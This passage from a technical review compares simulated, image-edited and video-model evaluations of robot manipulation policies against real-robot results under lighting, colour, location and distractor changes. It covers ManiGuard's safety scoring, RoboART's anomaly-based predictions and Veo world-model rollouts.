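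Their results for another policy, Qwen3-OFT, suggest another problem with editing images. Its success rate fell from 98% to between 16% and 18% at every altered exposure from eight times darker to four times brighter, and to nearly zero at most of the larger changes. The size and direction of the change made almost no difference in that range, so brightness probably didn't cause the drop there. A processing step common to all the altered images is a more likely cause. Running the base images through the same steps without changing their brightness would settle the question.

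### The same darkening in simulation and on the robot

One way to keep a camera's automatic exposure from undoing a brightness change is to make the change after the image leaves the camera. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the room light the same and halved every red, green and blue value before the policy received the image, both in simulation and on a real robot.

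The table compares the average success of four policies built on π0.5 over four simulated tasks, with about 100 rollouts each, and four real ones, with 20 rollouts each. The plain version uses only cameras, while SimpleTouch also receives readings from touch sensors on the gripper. TacImag predicts those readings from the camera images. TacitTouch was trained to imitate SimpleTouch but uses only cameras when it runs. "Clean" is the base condition and "Light" is the darkened one.

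| Policy | Simulated, Clean | Simulated, Light | Simulated drop | Real, Clean | Real, Light | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0.0 | 50.0% | 38.75% | 11.25 |
| SimpleTouch | 79.5% | 77.8% | 1.8 | 76.25% | 73.75% | 2.5 |
| TacImag | 73.8% | 64.5% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 46.25% | 8.75 |
| TacitTouch | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.0 | 72.5% | 66.25% | 6.25 |

The policies rank in the same order in all four conditions, so policy agreement is perfect. The performance drops agree much less, with a Pearson correlation of 0.13. In simulation, darkening hurt TacImag and almost no other policy. On the robot, it hurt plain π0.5 the most, though that policy had no loss in simulation.

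Chance could explain much of this mismatch. The real drop for π0.5 is nine rollouts out of 80, with an approximate 95% interval of −4 to 27 points. Yang, Wang and colleagues also matched the perturbation exactly, but almost everything else differed, including all the tasks. The simulated tasks involve lifting and placing bottles and cans and inserting a tube, while the real ones include plugging in a USB connector and wiping a board. The real policies used only a wrist camera, whereas the simulated ones used a head camera, with a wrist camera added for two tasks.

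The exact match is still valuable because nobody has to guess whether a simulated lamp and a real one are equally dim, and anyone can repeat the change on another robot. Halving the pixel values is also a fairly strong test of the policy. With the usual encoding, it corresponds to about 4.6 times less light at a fixed exposure. In Cowling's experiment, the room changed much more, but the light recorded in the images fell only 1.6-fold on the wrist camera and less than 1.1-fold on the front one.

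However, halving pixel values leaves out most of what happens when a room gets darker. It dims the noise along with the picture, whereas in a real dark scene the noise is larger relative to the signal. It also doesn't move shadows or reflections, change the colour balance or add blur. The test therefore measures whether a policy tolerates darker pixels, and it can't be used to predict what will happen when someone switches off a lamp. Nor does it show how lighting ranks against other factors on the robot. In simulation, shifting the camera lowered the four policies' scores by between 11.5 and 30.5 points, a larger drop than darkening caused for any of them, but Yang, Wang and colleagues did not repeat that change on the robot.

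### What a matched lighting test needs to record

The exposure mode determines what the experiment tests, so it should be recorded first. Cowling recommends locking the exposure at the training-data setting when measuring a policy's own tolerance. Automatic exposure is reasonable for testing how the whole robot will cope with a dim room, but the simulated camera then needs a similar adjustment, with realistic noise and blur.

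Experimenters should also record the camera's gain, white balance and backlight compensation, and whether it may lower its frame rate in dim light. Cowling warns that these settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera, so experimenters should read them for every block of rollouts. They should avoid correcting an odd setting between recording the demonstrations and testing the policy, since the correction would itself change the images.

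Images can vary even when the camera settings are locked. In *SimWeaver* (2026), three cameras of the same model had their exposure, gain and white balance fixed by hand, yet the balance between red and green on white surfaces differed by up to 39 units on the 0–255 scale. On one camera, the red level drifted by 29 units within five seconds. An experimenter also needs to measure the brightness, contrast, saturation and colour balance of the images in every condition and compare them with the training data. Taking the same measurements on the simulated images would show whether the change is equally strong in simulation and on the real robot. To study image noise, the experimenter has to save the frames uncompressed.

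Room light varies in direction and colour as well as level. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats these as separate real-robot conditions, including side light with strong shadows, a blue highlight on part of the scene, dim light, and pure red, green or blue light. Cowling's low-light condition changed all three properties together, because it replaced lamps and daylight with screened daylight. It also removed a bright floor reflection that the wrist camera picked up in normal light. Simulating such a test would require knowing the position and colour of each light source in both conditions.

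## ManiGuard: changed targets and locations, scored for success and safety

The tests described so far score how much of its task a policy completes, but a robot can put the right cup in the right place and still knock over two others on the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed an object's colour or the objects' positions, in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, and scored both success and safety. Simulation and robot agree well on how often each policy finishes its task without a safety violation, but hardly at all on how often violations happen. Whether they agree on where the changes do more harm depends on the definition of success.

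### Two scenes and two changes

ManiGuard has 200 simulated household tasks in six families, and Peng and colleagues recreated one task from each of two families on a real robot. In Clutter, the robot retrieves an object from closely packed tableware. In Cabinet, it opens a drawer without knocking over anything in the way. IDEAS Lab Northwestern's *ManiGuard-Bench* dataset gives the full Cabinet instruction as putting an object in the drawer and closing it, but in the robot comparison the episode ended once the drawer was open and its path was clear. The shorter task makes a drop in performance easier to measure, because every fine-tuned policy safely completed fewer than 2% of its simulated base rollouts on the full task.

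The three policies were π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, all fine-tuned on ManiGuard's simulated demonstrations. SIMPLER and REALM instead took policies trained on real data and ran them in a simulator.

The *Target* change recolours the task's main object with one of six saturated colours. In simulation, its shape, mass and friction stay the same. The *Location* change moves the objects but not the robot. In Clutter, each object shifts separately, and in Cabinet, the target and an obstacle slide along the direction the drawer opens. In ManiGuard's sample tasks, the shifts are about 2.5 cm for Clutter and 15 cm for Cabinet, so the change may not be equally strong in the two scenes.

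In each scene, each policy made 30 rollouts in the base condition and 30 in the changed condition, 15 with each change. With three policies and two scenes, that makes 12 matched cells and 360 rollouts in each domain. The 30 base rollouts all repeat one arrangement of objects, so they show little about how a policy would do in other arrangements.

### Scoring success and safety

Every rollout gets two yes-or-no scores. R is 1 if the policy completed the task, and ν is 1 if it broke no safety rule. Besides the usual success rate, P(R = 1), these scores give two more rates:

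- safe success rate = P(R = 1 and ν = 1)
- violation rate = P(ν = 0).

In these scenes, the robot must never drop or topple an object. In clutter tasks with a filled container, it must also not spill the contents. In simulation, a program checks for violations at every step. It normally counts an object as toppled once it tilts by more than 45°, and as dropped once it falls to within 5 cm of the floor. A rollout with even one violation counts as unsafe, even if the policy finishes the task. On the real robot, an operator judged each rollout.

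A policy can also avoid violations by doing nothing. ManiGuard therefore counts a rollout as *engaged* once any part of the arm touches a relevant object, and splits the violation rate in two:

violation rate = P(engaged) × P(violation, given engaged).

In the main simulated evaluation, fine-tuning lowered π0's violation rate among engaged rollouts from 30% to 25%. But it raised the share of engaged rollouts from 56% to 96%, so the overall violation rate rose from 17% to 24%.

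### The twelve matched cells

Each entry below gives the number of rollouts out of 30, first in the base condition and then with the changes.

| Scene and policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, π0.5 | 24 → 18 | 26 → 13 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 17 |
| Clutter, π0 | 23 → 15 | 20 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 20 |
| Clutter, GR00T N1.6 | 10 → 8 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 16 |
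| Cabinet, π0.5 | 12 → 7 | 16 → 5 | 6 → 4 | 4 → 19 |
| Cabinet, π0 | 8 → 1 | 8 → 2 | 9 → 6 | 4 → 14 |
| Cabinet, GR00T N1.6 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 12 → 9 | 21 → 4 |

π0.5 ranks first in safe success, π0 second and GR00T third in all four settings, both in simulation and on the robot. The changes lowered safe success in both kinds of test in every case except GR00T on Cabinet, where the real rate was already only one success in 30. Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results is 0.88 for safe success and 0.91 for plain success.

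The Pearson correlation for the violation rate is 0.09. *A Practical Recipe* warns that Pearson r can be unstable when the real scores lie close together, but the real scores here range from 0 to 70%. The zeros for simulated Clutter are not the only cause of the low correlation, since r is 0.02 for the six Cabinet cells alone.

The ranking of the policies by violation rate also changes between simulation and the real robot. All three policies have a rate of zero in simulated Clutter, but no two tie in either simulated Cabinet condition, which leaves six pairs to compare. On the robot, two of those pairs keep their order, one becomes a tie and three reverse.

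Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The claim about which policy is safer holds only if safety is measured by safe success rate, which depends heavily on the policy's skill at the task. Judged by violations in the changed Cabinet scene, π0.5 was the safest of the three policies in simulation and the least safe on the robot.

### Which scene do the changes hurt more?

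The table below compares the drops in the two scenes, in percentage points. Each entry gives Clutter first and Cabinet second.

| Measure | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success, simulated | 20 / 17 | 27 / 23 | 7 / 3 |
| Safe success, real | 43 / 37 | 40 / 20 | 7 / 0 |
| Plain success, simulated | 20 / 17 | 27 / 27 | 7 / 0 |
| Plain success, real | −3 / 37 | 7 / 20 | 0 / −7 |

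Safe success falls more in Clutter than in Cabinet for all three policies, both in simulation and on the robot. Much of this agreement comes from low base rates. GR00T had only one safe success in the Cabinet base condition in each domain, so it couldn't lose more there than the two it lost in Clutter. On the robot, π0 had only eight safe successes to lose in Cabinet, fewer than the 12 it lost in Clutter. Only π0.5 could have lost more in Cabinet than in Clutter in both domains, and its two simulated drops differ by a single rollout.

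Low base rates also inflate the agreement on the size of the drops. Across the six policy-scene pairs, simulated and real drops in safe success correlate at 0.81. Without GR00T, whose safe success on the robot was already near zero before the changes, the correlation is −0.17. The four remaining points are too few to establish that the true correlation is negative, but they do show that the 0.81 depends on one weak policy.

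Relative drops reverse the answer for the two stronger policies, π0.5 and π0. In simulation, the changes reduced π0.5's safe successes by 25% in Clutter and 42% in Cabinet. On the real robot, the reductions were 50% and 69%. π0 also had a larger relative drop in Cabinet, both in simulation and on the real robot. GR00T's larger relative drop was in Cabinet in simulation, where it lost its only success, and in Clutter on the real robot, where it lost both of its successes.

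With plain success, most of the agreement disappears. On the robot, success now drops more in Cabinet than in Clutter for π0.5 and π0. In simulation, it drops slightly more in Clutter for π0.5 and equally in both scenes for π0. The correlation between simulated and real drops is 0.44, even though plain success had the higher correlation across the 12 cells. A metric can therefore track overall performance better but track the drop caused by a change worse.

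Adding up the three policies' outcomes shows where the difference comes from. Each row of this table covers 90 rollouts.

| Scene and condition | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, simulated, base | 57 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Clutter, simulated, changed | 41 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Clutter, real, base | 48 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| Clutter, real, changed | 21 | 28 | 16 | 25 |
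| Cabinet, simulated, base | 21 | 2 | 42 | 25 |
| Cabinet, simulated, changed | 8 | 2 | 63 | 17 |
| Cabinet, real, base | 25 | 0 | 36 | 29 |
| Cabinet, real, changed | 8 | 2 | 45 | 35 |

Safe success fell both in simulation and on the robot, but for different reasons. In simulated Clutter, the changes made the policies fail without breaking any rule. On the robot, the policies completed the task almost as often as before (49 times instead of 50), but more than half of those successes were now unsafe. A developer who saw only the simulated results would work on task completion, when the more urgent problem on the robot was that the policies knocked over or dropped objects.

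### Why violations do not carry over

Sampling error accounts for some of the mismatch. A policy that breaks a rule in 3% of rollouts has a 40% chance of showing no violations in 30 rollouts. But sampling error can't explain the mismatch on Clutter. In ManiGuard's main evaluation, seven policies made 5,775 simulated Clutter rollouts and touched a relevant object in about 4,000 of them, with no violations. On the robot, 57 of the 180 Clutter rollouts were unsafe. Violations are rare or impossible in this simulated scene but common in the real one, so more simulated rollouts would not remove the mismatch.

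Safety is also scored by a monitor in simulation but by an operator on the real robot. If a cup slips from the gripper, lands on the table and stays upright, the monitor counts no violation, while an operator might well call it a drop. Peng and colleagues list the operator's scoring and the approximate match between the simulated and real scenes among the study's limitations. Scoring the robot videos with the simulator's exact thresholds would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in scoring.

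The simulated gripper may also hold objects too well. BEHAVIOR's documentation for OmniGibson, the simulator ManiGuard uses, lists three grasping modes. One relies on friction and finger force. The other two magnetize an object to the gripper when the fingers touch it, though one of these also requires the object to be between the fingers. ManiGuard tests each family with the same grasping assistance used to collect that family's demonstrations. If Clutter used a magnetic mode, a grip that would drop a real cup could still carry a simulated one safely.

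Even with identical rules and grippers, violations would probably be harder to predict than success. Peng and colleagues ran the same simulated scenario twice from identical starting states with the same random seed. Small rendering differences changed 39% of the pixels in the first overview image, and contact between the objects amplified these differences until the two episodes had different lengths, though both succeeded. A policy can miss a grasp, try again and still succeed, but if it topples a cup, that remains a violation even if it retries. *X2Real* found that repeated attempts helped a policy overcome differences between simulation and reality on general manipulation tasks, but not on precision tasks, where a mistake has worse consequences.

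On the real robot, GR00T's Cabinet violations fell from 21 to 4 after the changes, while its safe failures rose from 8 to 25. The policy may have acted more safely, or it may have stopped reaching the objects. We can't tell which, because the published robot counts don't separate rollouts in which the robot engaged with the objects from the rest.

Some kinds of accident do carry over from simulation to the real robot. In both, GR00T sometimes knocked over the object in front of the drawer before opening it. Simulation can also help make policies safer even if it doesn't predict how often they cause damage. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a policy trained on simulated demonstrations filtered for damage was 60% safer on a real Panda arm than one trained without the filter. The simulator only approximates processes such as breaking and spilling, however.

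### What two changes can show

ManiGuard's robot results combine the Target and Location rollouts, so they don't show which change does more harm. In Clutter, π0.5 succeeded safely in 26 of 30 rollouts in the base condition and 13 of 30 with the changes. If all 13 safe successes came from the 15 Target rollouts, recolouring didn't lower the safe success rate (87% in both cases), and no rollout with moved objects was a safe success. The reverse would be true if all 13 came from the Location rollouts, and any split in between is also possible.

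The separate simulated results suggest that the order depends on the policy. The next table gives the drops in safe success, in percentage points, over all 55 Clutter tasks. It also includes moving the scene to another room and rewording the instruction, both of which ManiGuard tested only in simulation.

| Change, simulated | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
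| New room | 10.9 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Reworded instruction | 3.6 | 1.8 | −4.2 |
| Location | −3.6 | 8.5 | 2.4 |

π0.5 does worst when the target is recoloured and best when the objects are moved, which even helps it slightly. Moving the objects hurts π0 the most. REALM ranked object pose second by averaging over policies, which could hide differences like these.

Even if the robot results were reported separately for Target and Location, they would be a very limited test of whether simulation and the real robot agree on which change does more harm, because the order of two changes would match by chance half the time. The results would also cover only one new colour and one new layout per scene, and they couldn't show how either change ranks against lighting, distractors or camera pose. Separate results would still be useful, and they would need no more robot time because Peng and colleagues have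 already run the 180 changed rollouts. They would give six comparisons between Target and Location, one for each policy in each scene.

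## Predicting the ranking from edited images and generated video

The simulated tests described so far all run on physics simulators. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) write in *Predictive Red Teaming* that matching such a simulator to a new scene, as SIMPLER does, can take months. Their method, RoboART, replaces the simulator with edited photographs of the robot's workspace, from which it estimates how often the policy would succeed. A second Google DeepMind project generates video of the whole attempt. Both teams ranked several changes by how much they harm one policy and then checked the ranking on a real robot, so their results directly test factor agreement.

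### How RoboART turns edited images into a ranking

Red teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses. Predictive red teaming starts with a trained policy and its success rate in the base condition. It aims to predict the success rate under each of a set of changes, and to rank the changes by how much they lower it, without running the robot in the changed scenes.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations, with objects in many places on the table. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. One might have expected the person to cause more trouble, so guessing is not enough to predict which changes will break a policy.

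RoboART starts with photographs from the beginning of demonstrations held back from training. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, alters each photograph according to a written prompt, such as turning the pink table mat blue or adding a large black trash can at its edge. Imagen 3 edits the images from the robot's overhead camera and wrist camera separately.

Image-editing models sometimes miss part of a prompt, so Imagen 3 produces four versions of each picture. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and picks the best one or rejects all four. Gemini receives a shortened prompt because the full one could make it reject many acceptable edits. The team used 100 edited images for each change.

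RoboART then feeds each edited image to the policy and reads off the embedding, which is the list of numbers the network computes from its input before it chooses a movement. If a and b are the embeddings of two images, the distance between them is

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. An edited image's anomaly score is its average distance from the few training images closest to it. Because the embedding comes from the policy under test, the same edit can score high for one policy and low for another.

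RoboART sets its cut-off for these scores from the base success rate. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of the unedited held-out images should score above the cut-off. RoboART then counts how many edited images score above it and predicts

success under the change = 1 − share of edited images above the cut-off.

Suppose an edited image has the embedding (4, 3) and a training image has (3, 4). Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more. The distance between these two is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If the five nearest training images are at distances of 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, the anomaly score is 0.06.

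Now take 100 unedited held-out images and a base success rate of 65%. The exact rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often new ordinary images exceed the cut-off. It puts the cut-off at the score ranked ⌈(100 + 1) × 0.65⌉ = 66th from the bottom. If that score is 0.10, the edited image is below the cut-off and counts towards predicted success. Doing the same for 100 edited images of each of four changes might give these results:

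| Change | Images above the cut-off | Predicted success | Real success | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | 38 | 62% | 65% | 3 |
| Red mat | 55 | 45% | 35% | 10 |
| Blue light | 70 | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| New table height | 88 | 12% | 10% | 2 |

The mean error is 6.25 points. The prediction puts the red mat and the blue light in the wrong order, so Spearman ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

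### Twelve changes on the robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two grasping policies for a Kuka arm. Both are diffusion policies, but one, the hybrid policy, leaves long movements through free space to a conventional motion planner. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 base rollouts.

The team then lit the scene in red, green or blue, and changed the mat to each of those colours. They added a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle. They also had a person stand close to the table, and changed the table's height. They ran at least 20 rollouts per policy for each of these twelve changes, for a total of more than 500 real rollouts.

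The table also includes a second test, in which the team computed anomaly scores from real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited images.

| Images used for the prediction | Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Spearman ρ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited | Mean error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real | Spearman ρ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real | Mean error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

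Each ρ covers twelve changes for a single policy, more than any other comparison of factor rankings described so far. RoboART also correctly predicted that blue light and a new table height would hurt the plain policy more than the hybrid one. SIMPLER's simulated tests gave no such evidence about how its two policies' weaknesses differ.

However, a method can reach a correlation of 0.8 without ranking similar changes correctly. Majumdar and colleagues report that the four objects and the person did little harm to the hybrid policy, the six colour changes did a moderate amount, and the table height did a lot. Suppose the real ranking falls exactly into those three blocks. A method that put the blocks in the right order but shuffled the changes inside each block would still average a ρ of 0.81. So the result is good evidence that RoboART can separate severe changes from mild ones, but weak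 evidence that it can identify which of the six colour changes to fix first.

With 20 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, even perfect predictions would show a mean error of about 0.09, because the measured rate varies by chance. The hybrid policy's mean error of 0.10 is close to that. The plain policy's is 0.19, about twice as large, although the paper describes errors of this size as roughly within the noise. If the real success rates were spread evenly from 10% to 65%, always predicting the midpoint would give a lower mean error, about 0.14, so the plain policy's predicted order may be more useful than its predicted rates.

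For the hybrid policy, edited images surprisingly gave better predictions than real photographs, even though real photographs contain no editing errors. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only about 20 real images per change, which made those predictions noisier. By a rough calculation, though, the smaller sample would raise the mean error from 0.10 to only about 0.13, and the error with real photographs was 0.20. Some editing errors may have happened to cancel errors in the anomaly scores.

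The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the settings. The team averaged the distances to the 5 nearest of 3,000 training images for the hybrid policy and to the 10 nearest of 500 for the plain one. Predictions for the plain policy improved with fewer training images or more neighbours. A developer who uses RoboART to avoid real tests would have to choose these settings without knowing which ones work best.

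The team also used the ranking to decide what new training data to collect. RoboART had predicted that blue light, a new table height and a blue mat would harm the hybrid policy most. Adding about an hour of demonstrations (roughly 100) for each of these conditions raised success there two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold under the other lighting and mat colours, for which the team had collected no new data.

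This shows that the predicted weaknesses were real and that new data could reduce them. It doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, because the retrained policy was compared with the original, not with one retrained on three other conditions. Since data for one colour also helped with others, a developer may only need to know that colour changes are a problem, not which colour is worst.

### What a first image leaves out

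RoboART can only detect changes that appear in the robot's camera images. Filling a can with sand without altering its appearance, for example, doesn't change the predicted success rate. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using physics simulation for hidden changes like this.

RoboART also uses only the first moment of a rollout. In a real attempt, the policy moves the arm, receives a new image and adjusts, a cycle called a closed loop. The policy may miss a grasp and recover, or drift further off course with every step. RoboART never carries out a movement, so it can't capture either outcome. It may rate an added trash can as harmless based on the first image, even if the can would block the arm later.

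The cut-off makes the *number* of flagged base images match the failure rate, but the images it flags as unusual are not necessarily the ones that lead to failures. For example, a policy might produce a very different embedding for a new mat and still grasp the object.

The prediction can be very indirect, as it was for table height. Imagen 3 recoloured the mat, and the team then zoomed in on the table to imitate a change in height. The zoom reproduces how the objects look to the camera, but not the error in reach that may cause a real grasp to fail. RoboART correctly predicted that this change would severely harm the policy, but part of the high anomaly score may have come from the recolouring, unless the real mat had the same new colour.

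The strength of an edit also depends on its wording. The lighting prompts specify an "extremely intense" colour, which is hard to match to a particular lamp, and the edited shadows don't move as real ones would. As with Cowling's dimmed room, a prediction about "lighting" applies only to the images the policy receives.

### Running a policy inside generated video

A video model can restore the closed loop. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) further trains Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The result is a world model, which takes the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot poses and generates the images that should follow.

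A rollout begins with an instruction and one set of images from the robot's four cameras. The policy outputs its next movements, Veo generates what the cameras would record, and the policy responds to the generated images. This continues for eight seconds of video, and then a person judges whether the task succeeded.

The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA for the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. The team compared generated and real rollouts for 80 combinations of ordinary scenes and instructions. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

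To create a changed scene, the team edited the overhead image with another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. A separately trained version of Veo then generated the other three camera views from the edited image. RoboART edited each view on its own, so a new object could have a different shape in each view.

There were four kinds of change:

- **Background:** a red, green or blue cloth.
- **Small distractor:** an unfamiliar soft toy 3 to 4 inches long.
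- **Large distractor:** a soft toy 10 to 12 inches long.
- **Object:** an unfamiliar item, such as a teacup or a kitchen brush, that the robot must now handle instead of the usual one.

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could. Researchers usually work in the other direction, starting with a real scene and trying to copy it in simulation.

### Four changes for one policy

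Choromanski and colleagues compared the four changes for the policy that performed best in ordinary scenes. Veo predicted that the two kinds of distractor would do the least harm, a changed background more, and a new object the most. Against the real results, Pearson r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06. They calculated both from success rates, but drops in success would give the same values because all four drops start from the same base rate. Both statistics therefore measure how well the predicted and real effects of the changes agree.

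With only four points, however, unrelated results would give an r of 0.86 or more 7% of the time. An MMRV above zero also means that the prediction reversed or tied at least one pair of changes, although the paper describes the ranking as accurate. If exactly one pair was reversed, the two real success rates differed by about 12 points, since (0.12 + 0.12)/4 = 0.06. The paper treats the two distractors as similar, so its description of the order would still hold if they were the reversed pair.

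A gap of 12 points could also be chance. The study used a little over 1,600 real rollouts. If each of the eight policies was run once in each of the 80 ordinary combinations, about 960 rollouts were left to test five policies under four changes, or roughly 48 per policy for each change. Two success rates near 50%, each measured from 48 rollouts, can easily differ by 12 points even if the true rates are equal.

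In the generated videos, the policy often moved towards a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, which may explain why the new objects were so difficult. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved towards a banana. A video model can reproduce this failure without getting the physics of grasping right, because the arm goes to the wrong place before it touches anything. The "object" change also includes a new instruction, so we can't tell from its last place in the ranking how much a new shape alone would matter.

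Veo underestimated success for these changes too. If it underestimates success more when the scene contains small or unfamiliar objects, it exaggerates how much those objects hurt the policy. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo still has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

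The team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the policy touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both with props on the real robot. Veo can therefore reveal possible hazards, but these two examples don't establish how often accidents happen, and accident rates were the result that did not carry over from simulation in ManiGuard.

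### Several policies under one change

Choromanski and colleagues also examined how well the predictions ranked the policies. For each of the four changes, they plotted predicted against real success for five policies and calculated r and MMRV. They report strong correlations, particularly for the background and distractor changes. The policies were harder to tell apart with new objects because all five had low success rates.

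New objects, the most harmful change, therefore gave the least useful comparison of policies. Researchers who checked only whether Veo's comparison of policies matched real tests might conclude that it handles new objects poorly, even though it correctly predicted that the best policy would do worst with them.

Other studies of video models have mostly measured policy agreement. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted an open video model, Wan 2.1, using 1,400 real robot trajectories. It controlled the model with the policy's internal representation of its planned action instead of the final commands, and used Gemini 2.0 to judge the videos. Across three laboratory tasks, r averaged 0.942 and MMRV averaged 0.044.

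Li, Zhu and colleagues then moved the same three tasks to an office, a living room and a kitchen, although the policies had trained only on laboratory data. The correlation was 0.927 and the MMRV was 0.047, almost the same as before. These figures measure how well simulated and real tests agree on the policies' ranking in new rooms. They don't show which room harmed performance most, although the researchers present the result as a prediction of robustness.

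The same study found a much weaker average correlation, 0.411, when the policies ran in a physics simulator called RoboTwin. However, the team passed each simulated image through the image generator MidJourney to make it look more real before the policy received it. MidJourney may have introduced changes of its own, so the low correlation can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

### Successes that would not happen

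Veo's predictions were too low, but video models can also show a robot succeeding where it would actually fail. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, measured errors in both directions. They trained a video model on robot recordings and on rollouts from LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks. They then ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, in both LIBERO and the video model, and had GPT-4o judge the generated videos. LIBERO stood in for the real robot, so the true success rates were easy to measure.

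With the ordinary policy, the video model underestimated success in all four groups of tasks. On LIBERO-Spatial, for example, it predicted a success rate of 69%, but the actual rate was 91%. When random noise was added to the policy, the video model overestimated success instead. In the table below, the first row averages the four groups, and the last two columns treat the noise as a perturbation.

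| Policy | Success, LIBERO | Success, video model | Drop, LIBERO (points) | Drop, video model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 67% | 42% | – | – |
| Noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 58 | −8 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% | 61 | 14 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% | 67 | 30 |

The lowest level of noise cut the policy's success rate by 58 points in LIBERO, to near zero, but appeared to raise it slightly in the video model. The success rates from generated video are imprecise (the 50% rate has a standard error of 15 points), so the apparent gain may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the large drop did not appear in the video model.

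Quevedo and colleagues note that the video model still ranked the three noisy policies correctly. The ranking would have been wrong if it had included the original policy, which the model scored at 42%, below the least noisy version at 50%. The model's error changed direction between these two policies, which hid the harm caused by the noise.

The main cause is probably that the generated videos showed the robot succeeding. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that their model tends to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, are a less likely explanation, because it recognized 95% of the successful LIBERO videos and very rarely labeled a failure as a success.

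This is a particular problem for robustness tests, because changes to the scene, such as a new camera angle or tablecloth, can make a policy move in unfamiliar ways, just as added noise can. If the video model shows clumsy movements as successful grasps, it will understate the harm from the changes that disrupt the policy most. A change that sends the arm smoothly to the wrong object may be easier to predict. That could be one reason Veo's predictions ranked the new objects as the most harmful change without overestimating success, although Choromanski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

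Yang's later paper, *WorldGym*, reports that success rates for several VLAs in a video model correlate highly with those on real robots. This correlation again measures policy agreement, which can be high even if the video model inflates success.

WorldEval's generated videos were also less accurate when the policy performed poorly. Objects more often changed shape, vanished or appeared without cause, and Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few failures. When one policy suddenly raised both arms, the video turned into a mosaic. They propose using such breakdowns as a warning of dangerous actions, but a broken video can't show what the robot would have done next.

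Newer video models still tend to show false successes. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared video models with real rollouts on tasks such as putting a banana in a basket and folding a paper box.

Video models entered in a public challenge often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1, the team's own model, came closer to the real success rates. Its training data included recorded policy rollouts as well as human demonstrations.

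Ma and colleagues also found that a good-looking video can be a poor test. Across the challenge entries, background stability correlated negatively (−0.45) with human ratings of how well the generated rollouts matched real ones. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show the effects of the policy's actions.

The tests of GigaWorld-1 under shift changed the colour of a container, the food inside it and the texture of the table. The generated scenes kept their shape, and the model could generate both spills and successful placements. These are individual examples without a success rate for each change, so they can't be used to rank the changes.

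GigaWorld-1 keeps the first image as a permanent reference, which could still matter for such a ranking. In 40-second rollouts, ordinary video models gradually altered the appearance of the objects and the scene. If a new tablecloth turned into a familiar one, the test would become easier as it went on. The permanent reference should help preserve the change being tested until the rollout ends.

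## Factor by factor: where the studies agree and differ

Few of the studies described so far published a separate real-robot result for every change they tested, so judging any one factor requires combining several of them. This section also uses four more studies, though each ranks the changes only in simulation or only on a robot.

### Two simulated rankings

*RoboLab* is a set of 120 simulated tasks for VLAs trained on real DROID recordings. Its sensitivity tests use two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the settings of each change.

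| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting (four kinds) | 96.7 | 88.3 | 19.2 |
| Background and table texture | 86.3 | 65.0 | 23.8 |
| Object pose (up to 10, 20 or 30 cm) | 84.2 | 43.3 | 20.0 |
| External camera moved | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

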